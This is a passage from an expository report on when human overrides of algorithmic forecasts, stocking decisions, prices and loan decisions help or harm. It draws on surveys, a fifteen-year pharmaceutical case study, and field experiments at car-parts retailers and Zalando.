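The test becomes harder to pass as models improve. With 50 errors to find, she breaks even at 60 wrong overrides, or 6.3% of the cases the model had right. If a better model makes only ten errors and she still catches 60% of them, she breaks even at 12 wrong overrides, or 1.2%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a related result for people who count the same evidence twice because they do not realise how much their information overlaps with the AI's. Once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than the person does using it. This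 happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person if the overlap is severe, but requires a larger difference in accuracy if the overlap is moderate.

The same threshold applies to a single case. With g = 10 and l = 5, the reviewer should override whenever she thinks her chance of being right is above one third, so even an ideal reviewer will make some overrides that are probably wrong. But her own stakes may differ from the firm's. If she gets 1 unit of credit for a right override and 4 units of blame for a wrong one, she will override only when she is at least 80% sure, and will miss many worthwhile overrides.

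*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses who should decide when there is such a difference. Suppose a bank wants to lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%, but its cautious loan officer wants 90%. The bank's model estimates an applicant's chance at 85%. If a phone call would move the officer's estimate to either 60% or 95%, the bank gains by letting him decide, because he would make the same decision the bank would make after hearing the call. If the call could only move his estimate to 82% or 88%, he would refuse either way, although the bank would lend. Xu proves that delegating benefits the bank only when, as in the first case, the officer would decide as the bank would with the same information. A rule that requires a human in every decision loop therefore makes some decisions worse.

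### The value of having someone answerable

A firm may want a person involved for reasons unrelated to these sums. Customers may prefer a named contact, a regulator may insist on one, or the directors may want someone else to take the blame. Let V be the value to the firm of having a person for such reasons, minus the reviewer's pay, and suppose V is 100 for the 1,000 cases.

The reviewer who made 76 wrong overrides costs the firm 80 but brings in V, which is 100. The firm is 20 better off with her, so it keeps her even though its decisions get worse. A reviewer who never overrides anything is worth the full 100, and the careful reviewer, who made 28 wrong overrides, is worth 260. If the firm cannot tell in advance whether a reviewer will be careful or careless, it may well prefer one who never overrides.

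A firm may therefore keep a person in the loop without believing that the person improves its decisions. Even if the reviewer approves everything, the arrangement may still work for the firm. It may have failed the baker whose loan the bank refused, because V goes to the firm and she gets nothing from it.

V also depends on whether other people take the signature seriously, which experiments on trust and blame can test. Aghion and Tirole mention a growing view among lawyers that liability should follow real authority, so that directors who oversee few activities would bear more of it than those who oversee many. A court that took this view might give little weight to the signature of someone who approves 1,000 files a day, which would reduce V.

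### What each reason predicts

Unmodelled information, ownership, internal politics and accountability should show up differently in a firm's records. In the models, unmodelled information is what the employee finds out, and accountability is V. Politics lowers α, because the employee knows the answer but recommends what suits him. Ownership is closest to b, his personal stake. Aghion and Tirole argue that people investigate more, and take a job more readily, when they control the decisions that matter to them, although their model leaves out how hard people work to carry out a decision.

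No single column of the table is enough to identify a reason. For example, unmodelled information and accountability can both lead to few overrides. The predictions are the author's inferences from the models above, not findings, and they describe what each reason would produce if it acted alone.

| Reason for keeping a person | Number of overrides | Size | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
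| Unmodelled information | Few, in cases where the person has news; fewer still as the model gets more data | Large, since minor news is not worth acting on | Up or down, depending on the news | Better than the model; the share of right overrides exceeds l/(g + l) |
| Ownership | Many, including routine cases | Small, enough to make the decision feel like one's own | No consistent direction | Little change or slightly worse; any benefit appears in how well people carry out the decision |
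| Internal politics | Many, especially when the firm sets budgets, targets or bonuses | Whatever it takes to reach the figure someone wants | Consistently towards the interest of the person or department making the change | Worse, with errors that lean the same way |
| Accountability | Almost none where approving is the safe choice; more where people get blamed for following the machine | Small, or a switch to the cautious option | Towards whatever is easier to defend, such as refusing a loan | No particular level, because the firm benefits even if the person adds nothing |

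## Surveys and a fifteen-year case study: what managers say and do

To tell these four reasons apart, a researcher needs to know what the software proposed, what people changed and how the forecast turned out. Many companies don't keep such records, so much of the evidence comes from asking forecasters about their work. Their answers show that overrides are routine but are weak evidence on whether overrides help.

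### How often people change the forecast

For *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, most of them American. On average, a quarter of their forecasts came from judgment alone and a quarter from a statistical method alone. For the other half, the forecaster adjusted a statistical forecast or averaged it with their own. Forecasters therefore altered two-thirds of the forecasts that used a statistical method.

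*The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) compares this survey with three others: Sanders and Manrodt (2003), Weller and Crone (2012), and Fildes and Petropoulos's *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* (2015). The last column of the table shows the corresponding percentage for each survey.

| Survey | Sample | Judgment alone | Statistical method alone | Both | Statistical forecasts that people altered |
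|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Manrodt | 240 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| Fildes and Goodwin | 149 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Weller and Crone | 59 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 58% |
| Fildes and Petropoulos | 42 | 14% | 30% | 56% | 65% |

In all four surveys, people altered well over half of the statistical forecasts. The surveys covered different people, so they cannot show a trend, and the two later samples are small. Weller and Crone's sample, which Fildes and Petropoulos give as 200 manufacturers, is also in some doubt.

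People were still doing much of this work by hand in late 2025. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 181 planning leaders. More than 70% of the companies had invested in advanced planning systems, but many planners went back to spreadsheets or older tools, and the report says fully autonomous planning "remains an aspiration". Gartner (2025), another advisory firm, also says that few companies use "touchless" forecasting, in which nobody routinely changes the figures. It blames poor data, managers' lack of vision and resistance from employees used to older methods. Both firms sell advice on such projects, so they have an interest in describing the job as unfinished.

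Garro and colleagues also describe a medical technology company whose planners had good reason to override its planning system. The system had the wrong lead times and production limits and incomplete stock data, so it recommended too much production even when the demand forecast was right. Planners compensated for these errors by hand until the company corrected the settings and improved its planning process, after which the demand figure fell by about $100 million.

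### What forecasters say about their reasons

In a working-paper version of the 2007 survey, which had 120 respondents, Fildes and Goodwin asked 60 of them whether accuracy was their main aim, and 93% agreed that it was. About 51% of respondents called promotions and advertising an important reason for using judgment. 46% said the same of price changes, 36% of holidays, 17% of the weather and 10% of strikes.

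These answers fit the idea of unmodelled information, but a company plans its own promotions and knows when the holidays are. Fildes and Goodwin point out that a statistical model could have included some of these events. In those cases, the person has more information than the model only because nobody has added it.

Some overrides are not really predictions. About 63% of respondents said they adjusted forecasts to allow for the different costs of forecasting too high and too low. A soup planner who expects to sell 1,000 cases might enter 1,100 to avoid empty shelves. This may be a good decision about stock, but anyone who compares the 1,100 with actual sales will count it as a bad forecast.

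Forecasters' accounts of their own habits are less reliable. In the survey, 69% claimed to record their reasons for adjusting a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, also studied four companies directly. None recorded reasons effectively, and many of the notes were in unintelligible shorthand. The researchers also found most of their survey respondents through forecasting conferences, and people who attend these are probably more careful than the average forecaster.

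Only 44% of the forecasters in the published survey said they reviewed whether their adjustments improved accuracy, compared with 53% in the smaller sample. Of those in the smaller sample who did, fewer than 4% thought their adjustments made forecasts worse, and 69% thought they cut the error by more than five percentage points. These are forecasters' opinions of their own work, and the survey data could not verify them.

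Interviewees were more negative in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harm that forecasts can do. Many said that managers' changes usually hurt more than they help, because managers often react to random variation and the effects of a response such as a marketing campaign take time to appear. But the study's focus on harm may have led interviewees to recall harmful cases, so their answers also leave it unclear whether managers' changes help overall.

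### Inside a pharmaceutical company

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching the work and checking the figures. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed forecasting at the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company over about fifteen years. Starting in 2004, a research team visited the subsidiary over about six months, watched two of the meetings where managers settled the forecasts, and interviewed seven of the people involved. The team also spoke to two developers of the forecasting software and obtained 3,264 forecasts for which the actual demand was known. Years later, the researchers returned to interview managers about what had changed.

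The company had bought its forecasting software seven years before the first visit. Before the purchase, people had often forecast by laying a ruler along a paper graph of past sales. The managers who chose the software voted nine to one for it over two alternatives, mainly because it was easy to use. The sales and marketing staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. By 2004 the company had long since lost the manual, and one forecaster admitted, "I don't know how it calculates."

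Each month the logistics managers produced a baseline forecast for every product, two months ahead. They first corrected the sales history for periods when a product had been out of stock. The software then fitted a trend to the history and extended it, which in theory completed the baseline.

The managers distrusted the trend. They believed that sales of a medicine build up slowly, level off and then fall when its patent expires, but the software could draw only straight lines. So they shortened the sales history, usually to two years and sometimes to six months, until the line fitted recent sales more closely. If the forecast still didn't look right, they dragged the line to a new position with the mouse.

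The baseline then went to one of 17 monthly review meetings, where it appeared on a large screen. The product manager could change it to reflect market intelligence, meaning news that past sales did not show, and the forecaster could challenge the change. People from market research, finance and the commercial side also took part.

At the meeting on animal medicines, the forecasts depended almost entirely on the product manager's knowledge of his market, and nobody challenged him. At a meeting on a human medicine, managers examined the last three months of sales in detail and looked for a cause for every rise and fall. Someone said November sales were high because the company always did better in November, and then remembered that it hadn't the year before.

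These meetings took about 80 person-hours a month, or nearly 14 minutes for each of the roughly 350 products being forecast. That excludes the time logistics managers spent on the baselines.

### What the work did for accuracy

The company had not kept the software's original forecasts, so nobody there could tell whether reworking them by hand made them more accurate. Fildes and Goodwin recreated them with a similar program for the 136 products that had enough sales history. The median error, as a percentage of actual demand, was 14.5% for the baselines that managers had reworked and 14.8% for the recreated automatic ones. The recreated forecasts used only 24 months of data, so the company's own software might have been more accurate.

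The review meetings achieved more. Managers changed 62.3% of the baselines, and the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. Only 51.3% of the changes made the forecast better, but the median error still fell because larger changes tended to be more successful.

Forecast value added is the percentage by which a change reduces the forecast's error. If R is the average error after the change divided by the average error before it, then

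forecast value added = (1 − R) × 100%

R is the percentage by which a planner's changes reduce the average error. Cutting the error from 100 cases to 80 gives an R of 20%, and a negative R means that the changes increased the error. Fildes and Goodwin calculated R for each product and averaged the results. Changes made in the meetings averaged 5.2% overall, but downward changes averaged 20.1% and upward changes averaged −10.7%.

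| Size of the change | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | −10.6% | 3.4% |
| 10% to 50% | −2.8% | 25.1% |
| 50% to 100% | −9.9% | 69.5% |

The direction of these results is more certain than the exact figures. The accepted manuscript reports 2,034 adjusted forecasts, but its upward and downward changes add up to 2,793. It also gives a value of 316% for the largest downward changes, although the formula cannot produce more than 100%. Still, a simple count shows the same direction as the table, with 59% of downward changes improving the forecast, compared with 46% of upward ones.

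Fildes and Goodwin think that managers made large changes when they had strong information, but that optimism spoiled the upward ones. No single reason for keeping a person in the loop fits this pattern. Where large cuts reduced the error, managers seem to have had information that the model lacked. But close to half of all changes were under 10%, and these small changes, made in both directions, seem to come more from a sense of ownership. The harmful upward changes could come from honest optimism or from politics, and accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two.

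### Who gained from easy overrides

The process survived because it suited everyone who had a say in it. The software vendor could sell one standard package and leave customers to adapt the forecasts themselves. One developer explained that a customer who wanted a new feature would have to help pay for it. Customers who had changed the forecasts were also less likely to blame the software for errors, and satisfied users kept paying for maintenance and upgrades.

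Product managers gained prestige by showing in the meeting how well they knew their markets. They could also push a forecast in a direction that suited them. One called the software useful but said, "no way can it have the market intelligence".

The logistics managers had to present their baselines to colleagues who expected a reason for every bump in the graph. A line that closely followed recent sales looked more credible, and the software let the managers keep refitting until they had one. Its limitation to straight lines was also convenient, because it gave people a pretext to make changes for other reasons.

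Senior managers received forecasts on time, from an apparently modern system, at a cost that was small compared with turnover. They also wanted all the relevant middle managers to take part, and showing the forecast on a large screen, where anyone could see it change, suited that aim.

One logistics manager recalled that logistics used to own the forecasting process while marketing owned the forecasts. Senior managers later insisted that everyone at the review meeting jointly own and agree the figures. Joint ownership makes it hard for a department to disown a forecast it has agreed to, but it also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a change that made the forecast worse, especially if the company has not kept the earlier version.

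Managers called the results "System forecasts", even though people had often reworked them twice. Goodwin, Lee and colleagues (2006) conclude that the software mainly gave people something to discuss, and that its statistics were secondary. Their paper, *Understanding the use of forecasting software*, is apparently an earlier account of the same company. People who debate human oversight usually worry that a person will simply sign off on a machine's decision. In this company the software's role was the nominal one, and naming the forecasts after it made the managers' own choices look scientific.

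The managers could change any forecast and had time to discuss it, but they did not have everything that meaningful control requires. They had little idea how the software worked and no evidence of whether their past changes had helped, so they could not easily recognise when it was better to leave a forecast alone.

### How the process finally changed

Managers did want better forecasts. They had made forecasting the subject of a Six Sigma project, a method for removing defects from business processes, which was partly why they gave the researchers access. But they looked for improvements within the existing process, and were sceptical when one of the researchers suggested that they might be using the wrong kind of software.

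The parent company initiated the change. Its regions forecast in different ways, and in 2011 it set up a central team to check and combine their figures. In 2013 it chose a forecasting product from SAP, a large business software supplier, for every region. The British subsidiary stopped using its old system in 2015. The parent company mainly wanted one system everywhere, and it did not compare the accuracy of rival algorithms before choosing.

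The new software no longer let managers alter the statistical model's settings, but they could still change its output. One manager who led the project estimated that forecasts for established products were now 70% statistics and 30% judgment, with an even split for new products. He also thought the average error had fallen by around seven percentage points, but had no data to support this. The company still did not measure how the overrides affected accuracy.

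A single case can explain how a process like this survives, but not how common it is. Fildes and Goodwin say they have seen similar behaviour in several other companies. Their account of people's motives is an interpretation based on a few interviews and two meetings, and they accept that they did not observe the years of change closely enough to analyse them in detail. Their finding on accuracy is not unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products.

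### Politics and ownership in other companies

Much of the evidence on political overrides comes from the people whose forecasts were changed. Fildes and Goodwin report that in a 1996 survey by Galbraith and Merrill, over 60% of respondents said political adjustments had made their forecasts less accurate, and only 15% had seen an improvement. In the 120-person version of Fildes and Goodwin's own survey, 57% said that senior managers changed their forecasts, in 29% of cases without consulting them. They suspect politics because they doubt that senior managers often have information that the forecasters lack. This is plausible, but the survey did not examine the changes themselves.

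The 47 forecasters in the survey by Fildes and Petropoulos rated interventions by senior managers as a minor obstacle to better forecasts, but put the quality of their own team's adjustments among the four biggest. Fildes and Petropoulos add that planning meetings, which companies hold to gather information from every department, make people intervene more often.

Studies of individual companies suggest that people bias forecasts on purpose to gain an advantage inside the organisation. Fildes and Goodwin's evidence for this includes a 2009 case study by Oliva and Watson of a process in which departments had to agree on one forecast. Sales staff gain from a low forecast, while operations staff may push for a high one to avoid running out of stock. If both attend the same meeting, their biases may partly cancel out, so a company's overrides can be political even if they don't consistently raise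 or lower the forecast.

The evidence on ownership is thinner. Fildes and Goodwin cite Önkal and Gönül (2005) for the idea that forecasters adjust figures to feel that the forecast is theirs, or because they don't trust the model. In the four companies they studied themselves, Fildes and Goodwin saw many very small changes, as if forecasters wanted to leave a "calling card" to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early. Later they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, so they wave the rest through. If this is right, the number of overrides depends partly on the order of the agenda, which is unrelated to anyone's knowledge of the products.

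At the pharmaceutical company, a senior manager on the central team said that working on the final forecast together made local staff feel empowered, instead of "just receiving a number from the top". This helps explain why the company kept human adjustments after it changed its software. It does not show that people carry out a plan better when they helped make it, which is the main business case for ownership. Testing that would require comparing results from similar teams that did and did not help shape their forecasts. Research on how organisations arrange this work is still scarce. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, list it among the topics missing from a collection of 21 articles.

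### Who decides on a loan

The pharmaceutical managers could change any forecast, but many bank employees have much less freedom. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) draws on interviews by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute. Banks commonly use a traffic light system, which combines credit scores and other data to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay. Green means approval and red means refusal. Unclear cases get a yellow light and go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision. Most systems use fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI is still uncommon.

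The staff who meet customers can see the scores but have no authority to decide when the light is green or red. They advise applicants, help them avoid mistakes on the form and can pass an application on to an analyst. One adviser remembered parents on parental leave who had seemed to have no chance of a mortgage. A colleague who handled such cases found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. Parental leave lowers income temporarily but is a weak guide to whether someone will repay in the long run, so it is an example of unmodelled information, like the baker's closed shop.

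That couple benefited because someone asked. A baker with a red light would need an adviser who noticed the reason for her low takings, thought it worth raising and knew whom to call. The interviews suggest that many advisers are poorly prepared for this. Some did not know whether their bank's system used rules or AI, or what its limits were. HIIG also found that nobody had a complete view of the process, and warns that staff who don't understand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

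A credit risk expert told the researchers that regulation requires a rating system but that "it's humans who make the decision". This fairly describes the yellow cases, but in the others the system decides unless an employee asks for an exception. The interviews do not measure how often analysts depart from the score, or whether the borrowers they accept repay. The analysts' influence on lending as a whole also depends on how many applications get a yellow light, and whoever sets the thresholds controls that number.

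## Company data: overrides of forecasts, stock orders and prices

A company that records both the software's original figure and the employee's replacement can check whether employees' changes help. Researchers have made this comparison for sales forecasts in several companies. In a few others, they have blocked some of the employees' changes to stock orders or prices to see how this affected profit.

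### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the percentage by which a change reduces a forecast's error. Companies calculate it for each person who handles a forecast (Doherty, 2024) and use it to cut out wasted work.

Suppose a planner at the soup company changes two forecasts. The lentil figures below are an example from Fildes and Goodwin, and the tomato figures are hypothetical.

| | Lentil | Tomato | Both |
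|---|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 600 | 1,000 | |
| Planner's forecast | 650 | 1,200 | |
| Actual sales | 580 | 1,180 | |
| Error before the change | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Error after the change | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Forecast value added | −250% | 89% | 55% |

Whether the planner did well depends on how the company combines the results. Measured in cases of soup, she cut the total error by 55%. But the average of her two percentage improvements is −81%, because the software's lentil forecast was so close that a modest mistake more than tripled its error. By count, half her changes helped. Researchers use all three methods, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

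A change in the wrong direction, like the lentil one, always increases the error, but a change in the right direction reduces it unless the change is at least twice as large as needed. The software's tomato forecast was 180 too low, so any increase of less than 360 would have improved it.

### Four British companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from the pharmaceutical company in the fifteen-year case study, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), shows that most of the forecasts came from the retailer, which changed only about one in ten. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. The findings on overrides therefore come from only about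 12,500 changed forecasts.

On average, changes made the manufacturers' forecasts more accurate, but upward and downward changes had very different effects. In the table, errors are percentages of actual sales, and "smaller" changes are those below the company's median size for that direction.

| Manufacturers | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
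| Mean error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Smaller changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Larger changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Downward changes reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them were extremely inaccurate. The smaller upward changes were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time.

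Fildes and Goodwin explain this pattern as they do the one at the pharmaceutical company. They attribute the large changes to strong information and the upward ones to optimism. They add that forecasters with uncertain information hedge by making a small change, because senior managers may notice if a large one goes wrong. Enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage the optimism.

Fildes and colleagues checked whether the forecasters had been right about a promotion and wrong only about the month in which it would raise sales. If timing were the problem, one change in the wrong direction should rarely follow another. But after a wrong-direction change at the manufacturers, 33% of the next period's changes were wrong in the same way, about the usual rate. For upward changes the figure was 43%.

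Fildes and colleagues tested whether a rule cancelling the smaller half of the changes would improve accuracy, using a set of forecasts kept back for testing, but the manufacturers' mean error went up. Many small cuts had been in the right direction, though too small, and the worst upward changes were large, so the rule left them in place. Small changes mostly waste time rather than cause serious error.

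Banning upward changes would have helped more. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the remaining downward changes would have cut the manufacturers' mean error by over 20 percentage points, averaged over those changes alone rather than every forecast, compared with 3.6 points for all changes together. They accept that few companies could adopt such a ban, since a planner who knows about next month's promotion has to be able to raise the forecast.

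### A drug company with offices in 35 countries

People did worse at Organon, a Dutch drug company. Its headquarters sent a statistical forecast for each product to local experts, who then made their own. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, concluded that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. In a companion paper on longer forecasts, Franses and Legerstee (2010) found that the experts' changes reduced accuracy at every horizon, though least for distant months, and that giving those changes less weight improved the forecasts.

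The software may explain part of the difference from the British manufacturers, because a bad forecast is easier to improve than a good one. Each month, Organon's headquarters refitted a range of models to the latest sales and chose one that had recently forecast well. Fildes and colleagues describe the British companies' methods as far from best practice, and nobody had tuned them.

About 90% of the Organon experts' forecasts differed from the model's, but not all of these were overrides in the ordinary sense. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) cites a survey in which 22 of 42 experts said they did not use the model's forecast at all. Those experts' forecasts tended to differ more from the model's and to predict higher sales. A company that counts every difference as a correction will wrongly assume that these experts checked the model's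 forecast.

The experts' adjustments to the model's forecasts were also largely predictable. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), Franses and Legerstee report that an expert's earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors in predicting the next adjustment. If the experts were responding to news, their adjustments should be hard to predict from last month's, so this looks more like habit.

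### Two experiments with car parts

Two field experiments at American car-parts retailers measured how changing the software's figures affected profit, which comparing accuracy before and after a change cannot show. Both compared products left to the software with products whose figures could be changed by merchants, the employees who manage a retailer's range of products. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that overrides reduced profit, while *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that merchants' changes increased it.

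| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Kesavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decision about a product | The sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used |
| Who made the final calculation | The merchant, after an override | The algorithm |
| Effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped | Products in their growth stage | Products with high margins or a short sales history, or from large suppliers |
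| Where they did harm | Mature and declining products | Some products with low margins |

The most likely explanation is the stage at which people intervened. A merchant who overrides a stocking decision has to weigh likely sales, margins and holding costs in her head. If she changes only the forecast, she contributes what she knows about demand and leaves the weighing to the algorithm. This fits Dawes's view that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it.

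Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. A direct test would require one retailer to let some merchants change the forecast and others change the decision, with the same software and products. The experiments also used different software, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the tool in the earlier experiment used rules of thumb, which should have made it easier to beat.

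The later experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and its web appendix includes a test for unmodelled information. A merchant's change adds noise of its own, so it makes forecasts less variable in their errors only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's mistakes. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, then

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance through var(η). But the changes tended to offset the algorithm's errors, which made the last term about −4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770 overall. The average change was only 0.32 units, so the merchants were not simply correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low.

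Kesavan and colleagues interpret this as merchants using private information. It is the most direct evidence of private information in any of these companies, but the merchants could have produced the same pattern by noticing a flaw that better software would not have had. The gain in accuracy also came from the 3% of products in their growth stage, for which merchants cut the average squared error by about 60%. For established products as a whole, the error hardly changed.

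The extra profit was just as concentrated, with about 97% of it coming from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. Merchants nevertheless changed the forecasts for around 80% of established products, regardless of margin. The retailer could have left most of its range to the algorithm and kept almost all of the extra profit.

### Pressure from store owners

A study of stocking decisions at a large American car-parts retailer comes closest to measuring politics directly. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should carry, and a handful of managers can override it. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe the results for one product category in the FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*.

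Managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they made an override they probably should not have, so only about one override in five was right. For overriding to be worthwhile, a right override would have to gain about four times as much as a wrong one lost. In about 10% of decisions, managers accepted the model's recommendation when they could have improved on it.

They did better where the model had less information. They were slightly more likely to override it for new parts and parts with volatile demand, and in these cases their judgment improved the stocking decisions.

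Some of the retailer's stores belong to the company and others to independent owners, who have to watch their cash and tend to see the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both. But downward overrides, which kept a part the model had recommended out of the store, made up only 7% of overrides for company stores, compared with 37% for independent stores. Downward overrides were worse decisions, because the store often went without a part that would probably have sold.

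The direction of the overrides and the loss of accuracy match what we would expect from internal politics, although here the pressure came from outside and did not increase the number of overrides. The comparison is persuasive because the same company and model served both kinds of store. Still, an owner who pays for a part months before anyone buys it may be right to refuse it, even if the retailer would prefer to make the sale. Choi and colleagues suggest selling on consignment, so that the owner pays only once the part has sold. This would remove the owner's reason to object without taking the decision away from the manager.

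The 7% figure is also odd, because it means 93% of overrides for company stores added stock. Managers may have wanted to avoid blame for empty shelves, or the model may have recommended too little. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Price cuts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set most of its prices. For each product in each country, it chooses a discount of up to 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who follow one part of the market closely, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They did so for about 7% of daily prices, on products that brought in about 15% of revenue.

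A second person, a pricing manager, then has to approve the managers' discounts. Pricing managers accept or reject products in batches of up to several thousand and check only whether the overall level of discount suits their country, so their control over any single price is nominal.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments in which Zalando blocked category managers' discounts on some products and allowed them on others. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. The researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank the discounts by how they would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithm's prices.

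The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and included only discounts in the worse half of the ranking. The category managers did not know about it. Blocking their discounts raised prices by about 30%, reduced sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit figure covers only these least promising discounts, not Zalando's whole business, and the percentage is inflated because some of the products would otherwise have made a loss.

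The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every discount, good or bad.

| Products with an approved discount | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (within chance) |
| Worse half of the ranking | −21% | +11% (within chance) |
| Better half of the ranking | −51% | −32% |

The managers' better discounts were therefore valuable, and the company could identify them in advance. Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking discounts that are forecast to do badly and allowing the rest.

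They attribute many of the bad discounts to category managers setting one discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. A manager may know that a style of boot is going out of fashion, but the same discount is unlikely to suit both Sweden and Spain. Interviews at the company also suggested that some managers overrode the algorithm because they could not see how it worked and didn't trust it.

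The ranking of the discounts came from the company's own forecasts, so its software could already estimate which price cuts would be profitable. The good discounts may therefore not be explained only by managers knowing things that are hard to model, such as news about fashion. Huelden and colleagues point out that the algorithm has to obey safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, and that managers can exceed them, so some of the managers' value may have come from having permission that the algorithm lacked.

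### Information, habit and politics

The evidence that people use information the software lacks is strongest for products with little sales history. Merchants improved profit on growing products in both car-parts experiments, and managers in the stocking study made better decisions about new parts. The large downward changes at the British manufacturers are also consistent with this explanation. In each case, people stepped in where the software had little data or where they had a strong reason.

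The case for overrides is much weaker for ordinary products. In their pooled analysis of six studies, Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm did not have. Forecasters seemed instead to react to irrelevant cues. In *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, Franses and Legerstee (2013) added the Organon experts' past judgments to the statistical models. On average, the experts' knowledge did not correspond to anything the models systematically left out.

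An override can also improve a forecast when the person making it has no new information. At the British retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than the company's forecasting software. Anyone who moved the software's forecast towards the previous week's sales could have made it more accurate, but a better program could have done the same.

Politics is harder to identify because, as at the pharmaceutical company, it can look like honest optimism. The stocking study could separate pressure from error because only some stores had owners who wanted less stock. The four-company study had no such comparison, so the upward bias it found is not good evidence of politics.

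### What accuracy and profit leave out

Fildes and Goodwin found that upward changes at the British retailer raised the mean error from 32% to 65%, but concluded that error was an unfair measure because the forecasters were often trying to avoid empty shelves. The forecasters still created a problem by calling the higher figure a "forecast", because colleagues could take it for the most likely level of sales. They also had not worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

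In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) report that people who know how rarely a product should run out tend to build that target into their forecasts, even after being told not to.

Better accuracy does not always mean more profit either. In the 2025 car-parts experiment, merchants increased profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but Kesavan and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of products in how much the merchants improved accuracy. An error on a high-earning part matters more than the same error on a low-earning one, but standard accuracy scores do not account for this.

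Profit over two weeks is also an incomplete measure. A fashion company has to clear its stock before the season ends, and a price cut that loses money today may avoid a larger cut later. Zalando's experiments were too short to show this. They also removed the managers' discounts while the managers went on watching the market as usual. If the company blocked half their discounts permanently, the managers might put in less effort. Fildes and colleagues raise this risk for any system that automatically corrects people's forecasts, and add that forecasters may exaggerate their figures to cancel out the correction.

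Average profit is also a poor measure of rare failures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook was listed at $23 million, and a mistake that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who stops one such error in ten years may be worth her salary, but such an error would almost certainly not occur during a two-week experiment. A fixed minimum price would also have stopped the £0.01 sales, so before a company keeps someone for this purpose, it should check which failures a simple limit cannot prevent.

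## Overrides in courts, hiring, lending and public services

The soup company learns how much it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast. A court can't check its judges' decisions in the same way, because it learns whether a defendant turns up for his hearing and avoids rearrest only if the judge releases him before trial. Banks have the same problem with the applicants they refuse, and employers with the people they don't hire.

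Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains ten of them. The court cannot observe which of the ten would have offended if released. If the judge is good at spotting risk, the other 90 are safer than the full 100, so evaluating the algorithm on those 90 alone will make it look better than it is. The judge also gets one-sided feedback, because she may learn that she wrongly released a defendant but never that she wrongly detained one.

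### A fair test for bail judges

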